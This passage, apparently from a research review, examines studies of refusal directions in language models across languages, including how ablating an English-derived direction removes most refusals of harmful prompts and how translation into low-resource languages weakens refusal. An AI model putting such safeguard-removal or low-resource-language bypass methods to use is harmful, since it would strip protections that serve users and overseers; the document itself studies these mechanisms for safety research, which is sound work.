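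Wang and colleagues checked for side effects only on Llama-3.1-8B in English. Ablating the chosen vector cut the refusal rate from 99% to 2% and barely changed the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (68.5 before, 68.0 after). Ablating two other vectors left refusal at 100% and 55% and lowered the MMLU score by more than two points. The paper labels these vectors "random", but they are differences in means from other layers and tokens. The comparison therefore shows that the extraction point matters, but it doesn't replace a control with truly random directions. Ablation might also reduce response quality more in other languages, which this check didn't cover.

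For addition, they used directions from English, German and Thai. Compliance fell to near zero in most languages, and in Gemma 2 9B the English direction reduced it to exactly 0% in most languages. Yoruba was again the exception. Adding the English direction lowered Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28% (the starting rate appears as 56.6%, 57% or 58% in different parts of the study). With the German and Thai directions, too, compliance stayed higher in Yoruba than in other languages.

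Gemma refuses over 40% of harmful Yoruba prompts without intervention and loses most of those refusals under ablation. Wang and colleagues' comment that refusal is hard to induce or remove where "the concept of safety alignment does not exist" is therefore too strong for Gemma. They report the effect of adding the vector only on harmful prompts, so their results show that it can raise refusal in many languages, but not that the extra refusals are limited to harmful prompts.

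### Parallel directions

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the directions being roughly parallel across languages. They computed the cosine between each source language's chosen direction and the difference in means of every other language, at every layer and closing token. The cosines were consistently high near the extraction point, at around layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, layers 15 to 19 in Qwen2.5-7B and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma 2 9B, but they are reported only as heatmaps, without summary numbers. The paper also plots the activations in two dimensions, with roughly parallel arrows for the languages, though the arrows are described in a footnote as illustrative.

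High cosines alone wouldn't make ablation work as well as it does. Suppose that the German difference in means has length d and a cosine of c with the English direction. Ablating the English direction removes a part of length cd and leaves a perpendicular part of length

√(1 − c²) · d

If the English and German directions have a cosine of 0.9, removing the English direction leaves 44% of the length of the German one. German harmful and harmless prompts would still be some distance apart, yet the model stops refusing. So refusal in German must depend mainly on the component shared with English, and the rest of the German direction seems to contribute little.

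The dataset could also raise the cosines. The prompts in every language are translations of the same source material, so any difference between AdvBench and Alpaca that survives translation, such as subject matter or bluntness, adds a common component to every direction. This is less of a problem for the ablation experiments because they measure refusal directly.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* also finds shared directions, using different prompts and a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. At layer 11, the harm directions have a cosine of 0.90 between English and Indic languages, and 0.95 among the Indic languages. A classifier could identify a prompt's language with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% by chance. The harm direction is thus shared in the layers that carry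 the least information about the prompt's language. But it is nearly perpendicular to the change that accompanies refusal, so the parallel directions in PolyRefuse may reflect a shared representation of harm as much as a shared mechanism for refusing.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) controlled the prompts more tightly. It paired each of 385 AdvBench prompts with a harmless version of the same structure and length, then translated the pairs into 17 other languages. The main refusal direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts outside English, but by a smaller margin. For Qwen2.5-7B, the margin was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in the other languages. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 2.8 in English and averaged 0.75 in the others. The margin was close to zero in the languages with the fewest resources. Some of this transfer comes from the fitting procedure, which rewarded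 separation in the other languages.

Ifebi and colleagues also report angles of 40° to 65° between the harm representations of English and other high-resource languages (cosines of about 0.77 to 0.42). These angles probably overstate the difference between languages, because they come from trained classifiers, whose directions are less stable than differences in means. They are therefore weaker evidence against the parallel-directions account than they seem.

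The near-zero cosines in some African languages are harder to dismiss. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) compared difference-in-means directions at layer 16 of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models. The cosines with English were between −0.15 and 0.14 for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, except for Swahili in Llama, where the cosine was 0.46. They did not ablate or add the directions, so their results limit the claim that directions are geometrically similar across languages, but don't show whether an English direction would still change refusal in these languages.

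### Do silhouette scores explain the weaker refusals?

The same model answers 2% of harmful prompts in English and 29% in Korean, a gap that needs explaining if languages share a refusal direction. Wang and colleagues argue that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. In their plots, the harmful prompts that models answered lie between the refused prompts and the harmless ones.

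They tested this by intervening with a "jailbreak vector", the average activation on answered harmful prompts minus the average on refused ones. Subtracting it from the activations of answered prompts cut compliance from 100% to between 0% and 25%, depending on the model and language. Adding it to those of refused prompts raised compliance from 0% to between 20% and 38% in Qwen and Gemma, and to between 21% and 100% in Llama. Some of these figures may rest on very few prompts, since Gemma answered only 1.4% of the German test prompts, or about eight. The experiment confirms that an activation's position between the two groups affects refusal, but it doesn't show that poor separation causes more Korean or Yoruba prompts to fall in the middle.

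To measure separation, Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score. For each activation, let a be its average distance to the others in its own group and b its average distance to those in the other group. Its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for a language is the average over all its prompts. A score near 1 means two tight groups far apart, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

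| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 0.389 | 0.306 |
| German | 0.218 | 0.241 | 0.288 |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 0.196 | 0.283 |
| Thai | 0.241 | 0.214 | 0.276 |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 0.288 | 0.230 |

English has the highest silhouette score in all three models, as the explanation predicts. In Gemma, the five languages rank in the same order by silhouette score and by refusal rate. However, Korean's compliance rate is more than five times German's, although its silhouette score is almost equal to German's (0.287).

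The explanation fails for Yoruba in Llama and Qwen. Yoruba has the second-highest silhouette score, after English, but by far the highest compliance rate. In Llama, German has the lowest silhouette score of the five languages, yet the model answers only 3.5% of harmful German prompts. Wang and colleagues respond that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact but poorly separated group, and that the compactness raises the score. This may well be true, but it would mean that the silhouette score doesn't isolate the kind of separation their explanation depends on.

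Halving every distance halves both a and b, so the silhouette s stays the same. In the worked example, the English harmful prompts project to 7.0 and 5.8, above the refusal threshold of 5. Halving all the activations would leave the silhouette unchanged but lower those projections to 3.5 and 2.9, so the model would answer both prompts. A silhouette also uses every coordinate of the activation, so variation in topic can lower it without affecting refusal. Comparing projections onto the refusal direction with the refusal threshold would test the explanation better.

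Silhouette scores for Yoruba also vary between studies. In Qwen2.5-14B, Ivanova obtained 0.085 for Yoruba and 0.356 for English, and found that the two languages' directions were not parallel. Ifebi and colleagues found that scores were generally lower for languages with fewer resources, including in the same Llama and Qwen models that Wang and colleagues used. They first projected the activations onto the part of the space that their classifiers associated with harm, which removes much of the irrelevant variation. It is still disputed whether weak recognition of harm makes models comply, since Aziz and colleagues could still separate harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC above 0.85 in most of 23 languages.

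### English and Chinese in a diffusion model

All the models in Wang and colleagues' study generate one token after another. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested transfer in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which instead starts from a fully masked response and fills it in over many steps. Each token can attend to the whole sequence, including later tokens. The model was pretrained mainly on English, Chinese and code.

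Shnaidman and colleagues computed a direction as the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then ablated it at every layer, token and step. They tested this on the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, using a translation model to produce the Chinese versions.

| Source of direction | Test language | Responses with a refusal phrase | Responses that a classifier rates safe |
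|---|---|---|---|
| English | Chinese | 97% → 1% | 99% → 31% |
| Chinese | English | 86% → 3% | 100% → 9% |

The classifier's ratings are the better evidence for Chinese, because the refusal phrases Shnaidman and colleagues list are in English. The baseline rates given for Chinese prompts are identical to those for English prompts elsewhere in the paper, so the two rows' baselines may be swapped. The model was almost always safe before ablation in both rows, so a swap would hardly change the conclusion.

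Transfer from English to Chinese was strong but incomplete. The English direction left 16% of responses safe on English prompts and 31% on Chinese prompts. The Chinese direction left 9% safe on English prompts, so it worked slightly better there than the English direction.

The transfer may work because the model processes English and Chinese in a shared form. When Shnaidman and colleagues converted intermediate-layer activations into predicted tokens, many of the tokens were in Chinese script, whether the prompt was in English or Chinese. In the final layers, the predictions returned to the language of the prompt. The researchers call this analysis purely descriptive, but it is consistent with a shared form and suggests that this form need not resemble English.

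They also ablated LLaDA's direction in Llama 3 8B, with no measurable effect, and concluded that the representation depends on the architecture. The experiment can't establish this, because the same coordinates generally have different meanings in two separately trained models. A direction copied from one to the other would probably fail even if both generated text one token at a time.

The direction also transfers between languages in LLaDA, which generates text by diffusion, so transfer is less likely to be specific to ordinary chat models. This result adds little evidence about how many languages the direction works in, because English and Chinese dominate LLaDA's training data and the model refuses reliably in both.

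### How far "universal" reaches

The three models that Wang and colleagues studied most closely date from 2024 and have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Later models may have had more safety training in languages other than English, which could change the baseline refusal rates and the geometry. Translated prompts also leave out harms specific to a place or culture, and the ways speakers of a language would phrase a harmful request themselves.

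The largest gap in the evidence is for low-resource languages. Wang and colleagues describe Polish, Thai and Yoruba as mid- and low-resource, but Ivanova, who extended PolyRefuse to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, argues that only Yoruba is clearly low-resource. Wang and colleagues also caution that their findings may not hold for languages with extremely little training data.

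## Does it still work in low-resource languages?

We can't tell from Wang and colleagues' Yoruba results alone whether a direction transfers poorly because the model was trained on little text in the language or because it rarely refuses requests in that language. Ivanova repeated the experiments in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Ablating the English direction worked in all three languages, but directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts worked much less well, even in the languages they came from.

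### What "low-resource" means in each study

Ivanova uses a scale by Joshi and colleagues (2020) that rates languages from 0 (almost no data or tools) to 5. The compliance rates below are for the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B. Ivanova did not measure compliance in Polish or Thai.

| Language | Resource class | First-language speakers | Compliance with harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 380 million | 4.9% |
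| Polish | 4 | 40 million | – |
| Thai | 3 | 20.7 million | – |
| Belarusian | 3 | 5.1 million | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 2 | 47 million | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 1 | 1.1 million | 87.9% |
| Tajik | 1 | 8.4 million | 92.0% |

The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's resources, since Yoruba has more speakers than Polish but ranks two classes lower. Ivanova describes all three new languages as having fewer resources than Thai, but Belarusian is in the same class as Thai on the scale, and above Yoruba. Only Bashkir and Tajik extend the evidence to languages with fewer resources than Yoruba.

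Compliance is higher in languages with a lower resource class, so comparing the five languages can't separate the effect of scarce training text from the effect of weak refusal.

Other studies use the label differently:

| Study | Languages it calls low-resource | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Polish, Thai and Yoruba ("mid- and low-resource") | none given |
| Ivanova | Belarusian, Bashkir, Tajik, Yoruba | resource class, and accounts of each language's corpora and tools |
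| Oppong and colleagues | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili | no threshold; they note that open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters have no explicit safety training in African languages |

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) treats six of its 12 European languages as low-resource: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Polish is in class 4 on Ivanova's scale, so the study's "low-resource" results may be weak evidence about Tajik.

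### Ablation with four source languages

Ivanova computed a direction from each of four languages and ablated each one while the model answered harmful prompts in all four. The table gives compliance rates in percent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The columns are labeled by the language of the test prompts.

| Source of direction | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
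| No ablation | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 (99.5–100) | 99.8 (99.5–100) | 97.7 (96.5–98.8) | 99.1 (98.3–99.8) |
| Belarusian | 93.2 (91.1–95.1) | 95.5 (93.7–97.0) | 89.5 (86.9–92.1) | 96.5 (94.9–97.9) |
| Bashkir | 5.9 (4.2–8.1) | 43.9 (39.9–48.3) | 72.2 (68.4–76.1) | 84.6 (81.6–87.8) |
| Tajik | 33.2 (29.6–37.2) | 71.9 (68.2–75.5) | 88.6 (86.0–91.3) | 92.0 (89.9–94.1) |

The intervals come from resampling the judge's labels 1,000 times. They account for the limited number of test prompts, but not for translation errors, the judge's mistakes, or how much each direction would change with different training prompts.

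Ablating the English direction worked most clearly in Belarusian. The model refused about three quarters of harmful Belarusian prompts before Ivanova's ablation and almost none after it. Ivanova also reports that the attack success rate rose from 16% to 91%.

The Bashkir and Tajik columns are harder to interpret. The model complied with 92% of Tajik prompts without any intervention, so 92% compliance after ablating the Tajik direction is not evidence that the ablation worked.

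### Correcting for the ceiling

Ivanova corrects for the high baselines by dividing the observed change by the largest possible increase:

Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

This equals one minus the ratio of refusals after ablation to refusals before it. A value of 1 means ablation removed every refusal, 0 means the number of refusals did not change, and a negative value means refusals increased.

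Three Bashkir results show what the correction does. Before any intervention, the model refused 69 of the 572 Bashkir test prompts.

- **English direction:** (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) ≈ 0.81. Refusals fell from 69 to 13.
- **Belarusian direction:** (0.895 − 0.879) / 0.121 ≈ 0.13. Refusals fell from 69 to 60.
- **Bashkir direction:** (0.722 − 0.879) / 0.121 ≈ −1.30. Refusals rose from 69 to 159.

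The first two compliance rates differ by only eight points, but the English direction removed six times as many refusals as the Belarusian one. The same calculation for every pair gives:

| Source of direction | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
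| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The correction makes Δ noisy, because there are so few refusals to begin with that a handful of prompts can change it substantially. Ivanova gives no confidence intervals for Δ. If we treat the baseline as exact, the interval for the Belarusian direction on Bashkir prompts is about −0.08 to 0.35, so the data don't show that this direction has any effect there. For the English direction, the interval is about 0.71 to 0.90, well above zero.

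Negative values are also not comparable between columns, because Δ can fall to about −7 in Bashkir, where many compliant answers could become refusals, but only to −0.05 in English.

### Good targets can be poor sources

The English direction removes at least 81% of refusals in every language tested. The Belarusian direction does nearly as well in English and Belarusian, removes just over half of the refusals in Tajik, and has no clear effect in Bashkir. The Bashkir and Tajik directions remove no refusals in their own languages. Like the Yoruba direction, they transfer poorly, and models answer most harmful prompts in all three languages.

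Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions fail on every target. The corrected values don't support this for Tajik, whose direction removes 63% of refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English. Ivanova counts the Belarusian direction as a success on Tajik prompts, where it removes 56%.

The English row shows that ablating the English direction removes 81% of Bashkir refusals and 89% of Tajik ones, which suggests that most of those refusals depend on a component that the English direction captures. The failures are therefore more likely to have occurred because the Bashkir and Tajik prompts gave poor estimates of that component than because refusal in these languages works through a separate mechanism.

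One reason could be a shortage of refused prompts. The PolyRefuse procedure requires 128 of them, and finding that many would take more than 1,000 harmful prompts in Bashkir, at a refusal rate of 12%, and 1,600 in Tajik, at 8%. These figures are rough, because the PolyRefuse filter doesn't use the judge's labels, and Ivanova does not report how many prompts passed it. The few that did may also be unusual, for example because they contain loanwords that the model recognises from Russian.

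Ivanova may also have extracted the directions for these languages at the wrong layer. At layer 30, where Ivanova took the English and Belarusian directions, the Bashkir direction has a cosine of about −0.01 with the English one, as two random vectors would. But the Bashkir signal aligns best with English at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at around layers 20 to 25. It is unclear whether Ivanova also took the Bashkir and Tajik directions at layer 30. If so, they may have failed because the signal was in other layers. If the usual selection procedure included other layers for each language and found nothing better, the failure is more informative.

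The increase in Bashkir refusals is unexpected, because the selection procedure is supposed to choose a vector whose ablation lowers refusal. The procedure may have chosen a poor vector because it had few refused prompts for validation. Ablation may also have damaged the model's Bashkir, and the judge may have counted confused replies as refusals. Results on harmless prompts would help distinguish between these explanations, but Ivanova reports results only for harmful prompts.

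A random direction would be another useful control. The Bashkir direction removed a quarter of Belarusian refusals but almost no English ones. Belarusian refusals may be closer to the threshold between refusal and compliance, so that many disturbances would remove some of them. This could also explain part of the Tajik direction's effect in Belarusian.

### Ablating works better than adding

When Ivanova added the English direction instead, compliance fell to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

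For addition, the limit is at the other end, because compliance can't fall below zero. The matching correction is the share of compliant answers that addition turns into refusals:

(before − after) / before

This gives 0.96 for Belarusian and 0.53 for both Bashkir and Tajik. Wang and colleagues' result for Yoruba on Gemma 2 9B gives 0.52. The effect is therefore partial and about the same size in Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba, across two models.

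In absolute numbers, though, addition changed far more answers than ablation. In Bashkir, it produced about 270 extra refusals, while ablation removed 56. Ablation can only show an effect on the few prompts that the model already refuses, where the refusal component is presumably strong. Addition has to work on all the others, including prompts that are badly translated or that the model barely understands. The asymmetry could therefore arise even if refusal works the same way in every language.

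Ivanova attributes the partial effect to weak alignment between English and the model's representations of these languages, and suggests that the effect is generally partial in languages where the model almost never refuses. Later evidence makes that doubtful. In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Faruna (2026) raised each activation's projection onto an English direction to a set minimum, so activations with lower projections were shifted further. In Llama-3.1-70B, refusal of harmful prompts rose by 96 to 100 percentage points in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. This shows that English directions can induce refusal in such languages, but it doesn't show that the effect is selective for harmful prompts, because Faruna did not measure refusals of harmless prompts in that model.

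### Evidence from other languages

Few studies have extracted directions from low-resource languages. In Oppong and colleagues' purely geometric comparison, most vectors from the four African languages had a cosine similarity below 0.1 with the English direction. Low similarity at one layer doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, because the vector may be a poor estimate of it, as the Bashkir results suggest.

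Krasnodębska and colleagues tested public versions of Llama models from which others had already removed a refusal direction. They measured the share of harmful prompts that produced a harmful answer. They do not state the language of the prompts used to compute the direction, so their results are evidence only about target languages.

| Llama-3.1-70B | Six high-resource languages | Six low-resource languages |
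|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| After ablation | 67.2% | 68.7% |

On average, ablation worked as well in the second group as in the first. The rates varied widely within the groups, but not according to how well-resourced each language was. Polish reached 88.9%, while German and Lithuanian were both near 50%.

Krasnodębska and colleagues may have narrowed the gap between the groups by how they chose their test prompts. They kept a prompt only if the ablated 70B model gave an answer that at least one of two safety classifiers labelled unsafe. In every language, this removed prompts that the ablated model still refused. Their result agrees with Ivanova's for Belarusian, but the selection makes it weak evidence that ablation is equally effective across languages.

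They also trained an ablated 8-billion-parameter model to refuse again, using preference data from one language at a time. Training on Latvian or Lithuanian carried over least to the other languages. Training is a different intervention from ablation, but in both cases the effect transferred better to languages with fewer resources than from them.

### Is universality a matter of degree?

Ivanova concludes that the directions are universal only to a degree. They transfer well from languages in which the model usually refuses, and poorly from those in which it rarely does. Ivanova classes English as safety-aligned, Belarusian as partially aligned, and Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik as strongly misaligned.

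The argument that alignment predicts transfer is partly circular. Belarusian would not count as safety-aligned by Wang and colleagues' cut-off of 10% compliance, and Ivanova gives it a tier of its own partly because its direction behaves like the English one. Belarusian does also fall in the middle on a separate geometric measure, the silhouette score. It scores 0.169, compared with 0.356 for English, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. But these scores come from layer 30, which may understate how well the model separates harmful from harmless prompts in Bashkir and Tajik.

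The data also fit a threshold about as well as a gradient. No source language in the study has a baseline compliance rate between 25% and 88%. Yoruba falls in that gap, but Ivanova used it only as a target. At the bottom of the range, the results run opposite to a gradient. The model refuses Tajik prompts less often than Bashkir ones, but the Tajik direction transfers better to both English and Belarusian.

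Translation errors could explain that reversal. Ivanova translated the prompts with Google's service and checked them by hand, using fluent Russian and some knowledge of Turkish and Farsi. Farsi is close enough to Tajik for a useful check, but the Bashkir check was the least reliable of the three. If some prompts lost their harmful meaning in translation, the model would be right to answer them. The baseline compliance rate would then be too high, and any of those prompts that passed the filter would make the direction less accurate.

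These results come from one model, and they don't show whether the poor transfer is due to the model or to the small number of refused prompts. Recomputing the English direction from as few refused prompts as Tajik provides would help answer this. If the English direction then failed too, the shortage of examples would be enough to explain the Tajik result.

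## When a model answers a harmful request in a low-resource language, what has failed?

A model that answers a harmful request in Amharic may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized it but failed to refuse. Aziz and colleagues argue that the gap in the models they studied comes more from the failure to refuse. Oppong and colleagues found so little of the English signal in four African languages that the models seem barely to recognize the harm. The two studies share some models and languages, so their results can be compared directly.

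### The case that models register the harm

Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The ten high-resource languages each make up more than 1% of the archive, the seven medium-resource ones between 0.1% and 1%, and the six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) less than 0.1%. The table gives refusal rates for the unmodified models.

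| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

Results vary widely among low-resource languages. Gemma refuses 86% of harmful Swahili prompts and only 1% of harmless ones, which is better than Llama's result in Japanese. Qwen refuses 4.4% of harmful Amharic prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusal rates give no evidence that it distinguishes between them.

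Aziz and colleagues looked for a representation of harm by pooling activations from the ten high-resource languages and computing one difference in means at the last prompt token. They used the layer where ablating this direction lowered refusal most (layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama). Projections onto the direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, and well above chance in all of them. Several languages had a high AUC but a low refusal rate.

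Harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages, which could explain why refusal didn't follow. Aziz and colleagues tested this by adding between 0 and 3 times the direction in steps of 0.25. In Qwen, refusal of harmful prompts rose in every group of languages, but it peaked at a larger multiple in the lower-resource ones. These results cover only harmful prompts, so they don't show whether the larger multiple would also make the model refuse harmless ones.

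Low scores don't explain every failure. In a later experiment, Aziz and colleagues added the direction only when a classifier labelled a prompt harmful. The classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful Amharic prompts in Qwen, but 52.1% of all harmful Amharic prompts were flagged, received the direction and still weren't refused. Some of those responses may have been nonsense, since the judge was told to count garbled or irrelevant text as a non-refusal. Native speakers who read Qwen2.5's Amharic output for Oppong and colleagues found the script severely corrupted.

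Refusal rates in low-resource languages are uncertain. For Qwen2.5-7B on harmful Yoruba prompts, Aziz and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 43.5%, while the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, which used a different classifier on translated responses, implies 26%. Judges that score harmfulness instead of refusal mistakenly count garbled answers as safe. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* found many garbled answers from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, but fewer from larger models (those with 27 to 31 billion parameters, and closed models). Among the larger models, refusals made up at least 70% of the non-harmful answers in every language. Nearly all the models in the dispute over low-resource languages have 7 to 9 billion parameters, which puts them in the range where garbled answers are more common.

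An intervention on individual neurons is also evidence of a failure to act, though less direct. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) identified neurons that contribute to refusal in each of ten languages, linked them across layers, and selected the links that each language shares with English. They then replaced the activations of the neurons in those links with their averages on harmless prompts. On translated AdvBench prompts, the share of harmful answers rose from 31% to 53% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 33% to 92% in Qwen3-8B. Masking an equal number of random links changed that share by less than a percentage point.

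Refusals outside English therefore depend on parts of the network that English refusals also use. Miao and colleagues also suggest that models understand the harmful requests they answer, but that these requests don't reach those shared parts. They support this with a model's correct answer to a general-knowledge question in the same language. That is evidence that the model understands the language, but it doesn't show that the model recognises the harm.

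### Sarvam-30B and the late steps of refusal

The most detailed evidence for a failure to act comes from Kompella and Mahajan's *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, which examined a single model, Sarvam-30B. This is an open reasoning model built for English and the major Indian languages. In 18 of its 19 layers, each token uses six of 128 experts, which are small feed-forward networks. The study covered English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and used 100 malicious prompts, each paired with a closely matched benign prompt.

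The harm directions for English and the Indian languages are nearly parallel in the middle of the network (cosine about 0.9), but the English difference in means is longer, at 37.4 compared with 22 to 25 for the others. The harm signal along this direction is therefore weaker outside English.

The change that accompanies refusal is almost perpendicular to the harm direction and grows with depth, from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. It also becomes more specific to each language. For every layer, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use correlated most with harm in each language. They measured the overlap between two languages as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either list. At layer 11, in the middle of the network, English shared five to seven of its ten experts with each Indian language, an average overlap of 0.43. At layer 18, at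 the end, it shared at most two, and the average overlap was 0.03, where chance would give 0.04. Kompella and Mahajan propose this divergence as a possible cause of the safety gap, but they did not alter the routing to see whether refusal changed.

Adding the harm direction once, at layer 10 of a single forward pass, made a refusal token about five times as likely according to a readout at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers and had disappeared by the output. With the direction added at every step of generation, the model refused 65% of the malicious prompts it had previously answered (95% interval 50% to 78%) and 4% of benign prompts (1% to 13%). A random direction of equal length produced refusals on about 13% of the malicious prompts.

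This result is stronger evidence of recognition than an AUC. Malicious and benign prompts received the same vector at the same dose, so the difference in outcome must come from something the model already represented about the prompts. The benign twins also make it unlikely that the model was responding to topic or length. But Sarvam-30B was built for these languages, and Aziz and colleagues class Hindi as medium-resource, so the finding may not extend to a language that a model handles poorly.

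Kompella and Mahajan compared other ways of restoring refusal by how much they raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. In this model, the last attention layer makes refusal less likely, while the experts in the same layer make it more likely.

| Intervention | Answered malicious prompts that became refusals | Perplexity relative to the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
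| Add the harm direction at every step | 65% | not measured |
| Halve the output of the last attention layer | 54% | 1.09 |
| Quarter the output of the last attention layer | 37% | 1.92 |
| Double the output of the last layer's experts | 50% of six prompts, with degraded text | 2.16 |
| Triple the output of the expert that processes every token | 0% | 23.7 |
| Edit or remove single attention heads | 0–3% | 0.94–1.01 |

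Halving the attention output caused a refusal on only one of 35 benign prompts, but strengthening the experts damaged the text before it restored clean refusals. The percentages come from different sets of prompts, so small differences between rows mean little. The test of single-head edits was also weaker, because generation stopped before most responses had clearly refused or complied. Even so, the first two rows suggest that the refusal mechanism is intact in these languages and needs either a stronger input or less opposition.

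Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, showed a similar loss of overlap in the late layers. It answered 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7% in English. Strengthening its late experts raised refusal by 24 percentage points, to 59%, but strengthening them further broke the model. Kompella and Mahajan didn't replicate the finding about generation steps in this model because this version of Qwen does not write a reasoning trace.

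### The case that the harm does not register

Oppong and colleagues built LoDNA, a dataset in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, from Do-Not-Answer, a collection of questions that a responsible model should decline. They translated each question with Google Translate and had native speakers correct the translation. Native speakers then wrote a second version using the phrasing and setting of their own community. If models failed mainly because of cultural references, the corrected translations should keep much more of the English signal than the localised versions.

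The study measured how much of the English direction reappears in each language. With r(English) as the difference in means between unsafe and safe English prompts, and r(target) as the same difference in the other language,

retained component = 100 × (r(target) · r(English)) / (r(English) · r(English))

This equals the cosine between the two vectors times the ratio of their lengths. A value of 100% means harmful prompts in the target language move as far along the English direction as they do in English. The table gives the literal version first and the localised one second. All values are from layer 16.

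| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

All twelve pairs except Swahili in Llama stay under 10%. Localising a prompt changes the figure by at most about three percentage points, so cultural phrasing accounts for little of the loss. Most of the loss occurs because the vectors in the African languages point mostly in a different direction from the English one. Dividing each retained component by the cosine of its angle to English shows that these vectors are still 28% to 61% as long as the English one.

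The choice of safe prompts could explain much of that angle. The harmful prompts are translations of Do-Not-Answer, but the safe ones come from unrelated sources, with parallel English–Twi text used for Twi, instruction data for the other three languages, and another dataset for English. Each vector therefore mixes harm with the difference between two corpora, and that difference varies by language. Oppong and colleagues read the high cosines between the literal and localised vectors (0.95 to 0.996) as a sign that the models encode the concepts, but the cosines could also be high because both vectors subtract the same average over safe prompts.

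The behavioural evidence has a similar weakness. Oppong and colleagues measured refusal by adding up the probabilities of several standard refusal phrases. The total averaged 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones, and was 0.22% for literal prompts in Swahili. Aziz and colleagues used a judge instead, and found that Llama refused 39% of harmful Swahili prompts and Qwen refused 23%. The prompts differ, and Do-Not-Answer includes milder requests, but a gap this large suggests that the fixed phrases miss most refusals.

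Oppong and colleagues conclude that models encode the concepts in the requests but don't route them to the safety mechanism, which is close to Aziz and colleagues' position. Their main example is a coherent Swahili answer from Mistral to a harmful request, which they take as proof that the model understood it. But in a note beside the output, they write that the model failed to understand the literal version and had a limited understanding of the localised one. They describe their evidence as correlational and call for causal tests.

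### Both failures, at different levels of resources

Ifebi and colleagues suggest that what has failed depends on the language. Their benchmark, Minionese, groups 18 languages into four tiers, with English and Spanish in the first, Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili in the third, and Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese in the fourth. On average, Llama-3.1-8B complies with about 8% of translated harmful prompts in the first tier and over 70% in the third and fourth.

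Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each language's activations to test whether any direction could decode harm in that language. In Llama, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B (a multilingual model from Cohere), the AUC was at least 0.85 throughout the top three tiers. For Yoruba and Zulu, it approached chance in the late layers. The researchers infer that the third tier has a usable signal that falls short of the refusal threshold, while in the lowest tier the signal collapses.

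This account fits the AUCs better than it fits some of their other measurements. They also sorted each language and layer into three types of failure: harm too weakly represented, harm represented but refusal suppressed, or both signals weak. Nearly all the results fell into the third type, and none fell into the second. The sorting depends on a fixed threshold of 0.95 for the projection onto the refusal direction, and they did not base this threshold on the point where the models start to refuse.

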